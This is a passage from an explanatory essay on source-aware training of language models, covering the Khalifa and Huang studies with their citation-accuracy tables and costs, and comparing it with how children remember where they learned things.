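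Developers can mark the sources in a model's training text much more precisely. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues did this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier built from its subjects' surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued a model's pretraining on these documents and their identifiers, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. The fine-tuning covered only some of the documents, so they could test whether the model could cite the rest.

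The model could cite these documents reasonably well, but this depended on how it was trained. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. In early trials, this led the model to attach a document's identifier to facts from its neighbours, so the researchers stopped tokens in one document from attending to those in another. They also found that the model had to be trained on the same facts in different arrangements, because when the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model learned to produce it after the full text but not after a single fact.

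Real documents are longer and less uniform, and they overlap. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on such documents in *Cite Pretrain*. Their corpus of about 392 million tokens came from Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers from arXiv, and RepliQA, a set of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Document titles served as identifiers, and a language model wrote new ones where titles were missing, poor or duplicated.

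They compared two ways of teaching the titles. The simpler one put the title at the end of each chunk of text. The other added practice in going from source to content and from content to source. For the first, a language model wrote questions about the content of a named document. For the second, it wrote questions that drew on several related documents, with answers that cited their titles. The practice text came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the size of the corpus.

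All the models then received the same fine-tuning on how to answer with citations. During the test, they had no documents in their context and could cite only titles in the corpus, so they could cite a wrong source but not an invented one. The table gives the share of correct citations by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Training before fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
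|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Source to content | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Content to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, the citation had to be to the exact document the question came from.

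Titles at the end barely helped. Practice in both directions helped a lot everywhere except on Wikipedia, where the model did fairly well without extra training, probably because an article's title is usually the name of the thing in the question. Larger models did better, with a 14-billion-weight version reaching 30.8 per cent on the invented documents, but around two thirds of the citations were still wrong.

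GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than any of these models, but its citations were right 23.0 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and never on Common Crawl or the scientific papers. The comparison is rather unfair because GPT-4.1 had no training on these identifiers, some of which the researchers had made up for the study, and they could not restrict its citations to existing titles.

### Knowing a document and citing it

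Another test shows why putting titles at the end failed. Huang and colleagues trained models on the invented documents alone. They then gave each model either a whole document or a question with the model's own answer, and checked whether the model ranked the right title first.

| Training | Shown the whole document | Shown a question and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27.0% | 7.8% |
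| Title at the end, repeated more often | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Both directions | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Repetition taught the model which title follows which text but did not help it find the title from a fact. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' model could complete some capitals in one sentence form but not in another. The children in Roberts and colleagues' first experiment also heard a lot about the details and the sessions without learning to connect them. Both the children and the model trained on titles needed practice connecting information to its source.

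The model might have guessed the titles from the subject of the question. To check this, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average, so picking the closest one would rarely have worked. The model's citations were correct 55.9 per cent of the time when the right title was easiest to guess, and still 40.0 per cent of the time when it was hardest. Guessing therefore helped, but the model had also learned links between facts and titles.

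### Using the weights and a search together

A model that can cite from its weights can also use search results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their model to do both and tested it with better and worse search results. They also tried a system that answered from the search results first and used the combined model only if it judged those results insufficient. The table shows how often the answers about the invented documents were correct.

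| Method | Good search results | Poor search results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Search only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Weights and search combined | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Search first, combined model if needed | 62.5% | 32.9% |

When the search worked well, the weights added almost nothing, so they were mainly useful as a backup. Huang and colleagues report a broadly similar pattern when they also consider citation quality, and found that combining both sources generally did best.

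Choosing between the two sources when they disagree is harder than naming them. With good search results, the model answered 8.3 per cent of the questions correctly from its weights but wrongly from the search. The system that searched first got only 6.0 per cent of these right, because it nearly always followed the documents. The combined model, which could name both sources, got 51.8 per cent of them right, but it also gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions that only the search had answered correctly.

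### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to rely on some kinds of text more than others. In a 2023 experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements that matched made-up names to famous people. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags, but only those with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. When the researchers later trained the models on statements about new names, the models made more use of those with the first tag, although nothing in the new data showed which tag was reliable.

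The tag therefore affected how much the models learned from a text. Robinson and Whitcombe's nursery children also took the source into account, but they responded to what the experimenter could have found out on that occasion, while the models responded to how reliable text with that tag had been.

The experiment shows that a model can use a source, which is different from being able to name it. Huang and colleagues describe related work by Gao and colleagues (2025), who put short hints about the source before pretraining documents. The hints could steer the model's behaviour but did not enable it to cite, much as some preschoolers can use a source they cannot name. Training a model to produce titles teaches it to name sources but does not by itself teach it which titles deserve trust.

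### A memory of the source, or one more fact?

When a model trained by Huang and colleagues cites a title, it is recalling something it learned by association, much as it might name a country's capital. Huang and colleagues argue that such a citation is evidence of both where the model's knowledge came from and what supports it. They have good evidence that the cited sources support the model's knowledge, but their claim about its origin is harder to defend.

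Qwen had already learned a great deal from Wikipedia before the experiment started. If it then learned to attach an article's title to a fact it already knew, the citation would point to a page that supports the fact but would be wrong about where Qwen first learned it. The invented documents avoid this problem because Qwen could not have been trained on their contents before. Even with these documents, though, most of the training text was questions and answers that another model had written from them. Qwen may have learned a fact mainly from those questions and answers and still cited the original document.

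Huang and colleagues also found that their best model, when asked about the invented documents, gave the right citation but the wrong answer in 6.2 per cent of examples. The model must sometimes have found the title through the question, without recalling the fact that the document contained.

A child who has heard "you wore the flag badge the day I was a cowgirl" might also just be repeating a sentence. Roberts and colleagues accept that the tag may have worked as a label, and that their experiment cannot distinguish this from a richer memory of the session. But a child who was there can check the label against other memories, such as the photographer's hat or what happened next. If the photographer had named the wrong costume, some of the older children would probably have noticed. A model trained on a document with the wrong title has no memory of the training session that could expose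 the mistake, though it might detect a mismatch between the title and the contents.

Source-aware training provides source labels, which human memories mostly lack, so a model that learns them well has less to infer. This makes its citations useful, but learning to cite this way is closer to memorizing a reference than to learning how to judge where a memory came from.

### What each remedy costs

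Training children at the time of recall takes little effort. Most children in Thierry and Spence's study needed about one practice question before they reached the required run of correct answers. An interviewer can also use this training without knowing what really happened, which matters with a child witness. Tagging details during learning takes more effort and foresight. The photographer had to link each of 21 details to its session in about 15 minutes, and she knew in advance which ones the interviewer would ask about.

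For a language model, the computation needed for tagging depends on the amount of text. Huang and colleagues' longest training run for the 7-billion-weight model took 320 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 hours for the run with titles at the end. If processor time grew in proportion to the corpus, training a model of the same size on a trillion tokens would take about 800,000 hours, and developers pretrain models on several trillion. Another model would also have to write some seven trillion tokens of practice text.

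Extra training on a narrow set of documents can damage what a model already knows. Qwen became much worse at predicting ordinary articles after training on the invented documents alone, with practice in both directions. Its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.71 to 26.52. The identifiers probably did not cause this, because perplexity rose even further, to 32.15, when the researchers trained the model on the same documents without titles. Accuracy on a general knowledge quiz fell from 56.0 to about 50 per cent in both cases.

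Retrieval avoids most of this by replacing the memory judgement with an external record. The model can copy a title from its context instead of recalling it, and developers can add or correct a document without retraining the model. But Huang and colleagues estimate that answering each question with retrieval takes about 130 times as many input tokens as answering from the weights. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that a model may not rely on the documents it retrieves. Models with search still cite pages that do not support their claims.
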